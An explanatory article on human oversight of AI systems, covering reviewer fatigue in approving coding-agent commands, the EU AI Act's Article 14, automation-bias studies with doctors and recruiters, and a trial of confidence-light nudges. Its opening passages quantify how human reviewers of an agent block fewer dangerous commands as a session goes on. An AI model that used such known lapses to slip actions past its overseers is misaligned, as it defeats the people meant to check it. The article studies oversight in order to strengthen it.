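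Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% were dangerous, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Testing reviewers on commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

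Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption, and the same rates may not apply to other products. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with how people would be expected to behave when answering the same question dozens of times. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Users apparently exercise judgment when a decision is large enough, so an agent that asks them to approve one plan may get better oversight than one that asks about fifty commands.

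### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This requirement will apply once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, and the Act doesn't require a person to check every output.

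Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). The paper turns this requirement into questions for a company that sorts job applications with a language model, such as which design choices counteract the bias and whether recruiters can adjust a ranking themselves.

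Critics doubt that people can review AI output as well as the article expects. Doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course that included critical evaluation of AI output still scored lower when given flawed advice, so awareness alone is a weak defense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial gap in those decisions. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that pathologists who leave routine blood smears to an AI may gradually lose the practice they need to notice when it is wrong.

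When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of errors, 4% get past both. If each catches 31%, the rate for rule errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, 48% get past both, and more do if both reviewers find the same errors hard to catch.

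One reply to the critics is that Article 14 regulates the design of a system and doesn't guarantee that people will catch every error. A provider could therefore be expected to show that its overseers catch enough errors, for instance in a test with planted ones, though the article sets no minimum catch rate. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* recommends presenting confidence and explanations in a way that requires doctors to evaluate them, and having doctors explicitly confirm each recommendation before it enters a patient's record. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is a reason to doubt that confirmation helps much when people must give it many times a day.

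Another approach is to give reviewers their own AI assistant. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with the help of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three models of other families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

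The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, and the interval includes a very small benefit. But the approach uses people's trust in machines instead of trying to reduce it, and gives them a reason to look harder at particular cases. It also makes the review depend on another confidence score, which someone has to calibrate. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If all the models had learned the same outdated guideline, the light would be green, and the doctor would have one more reason to accept the mistake.
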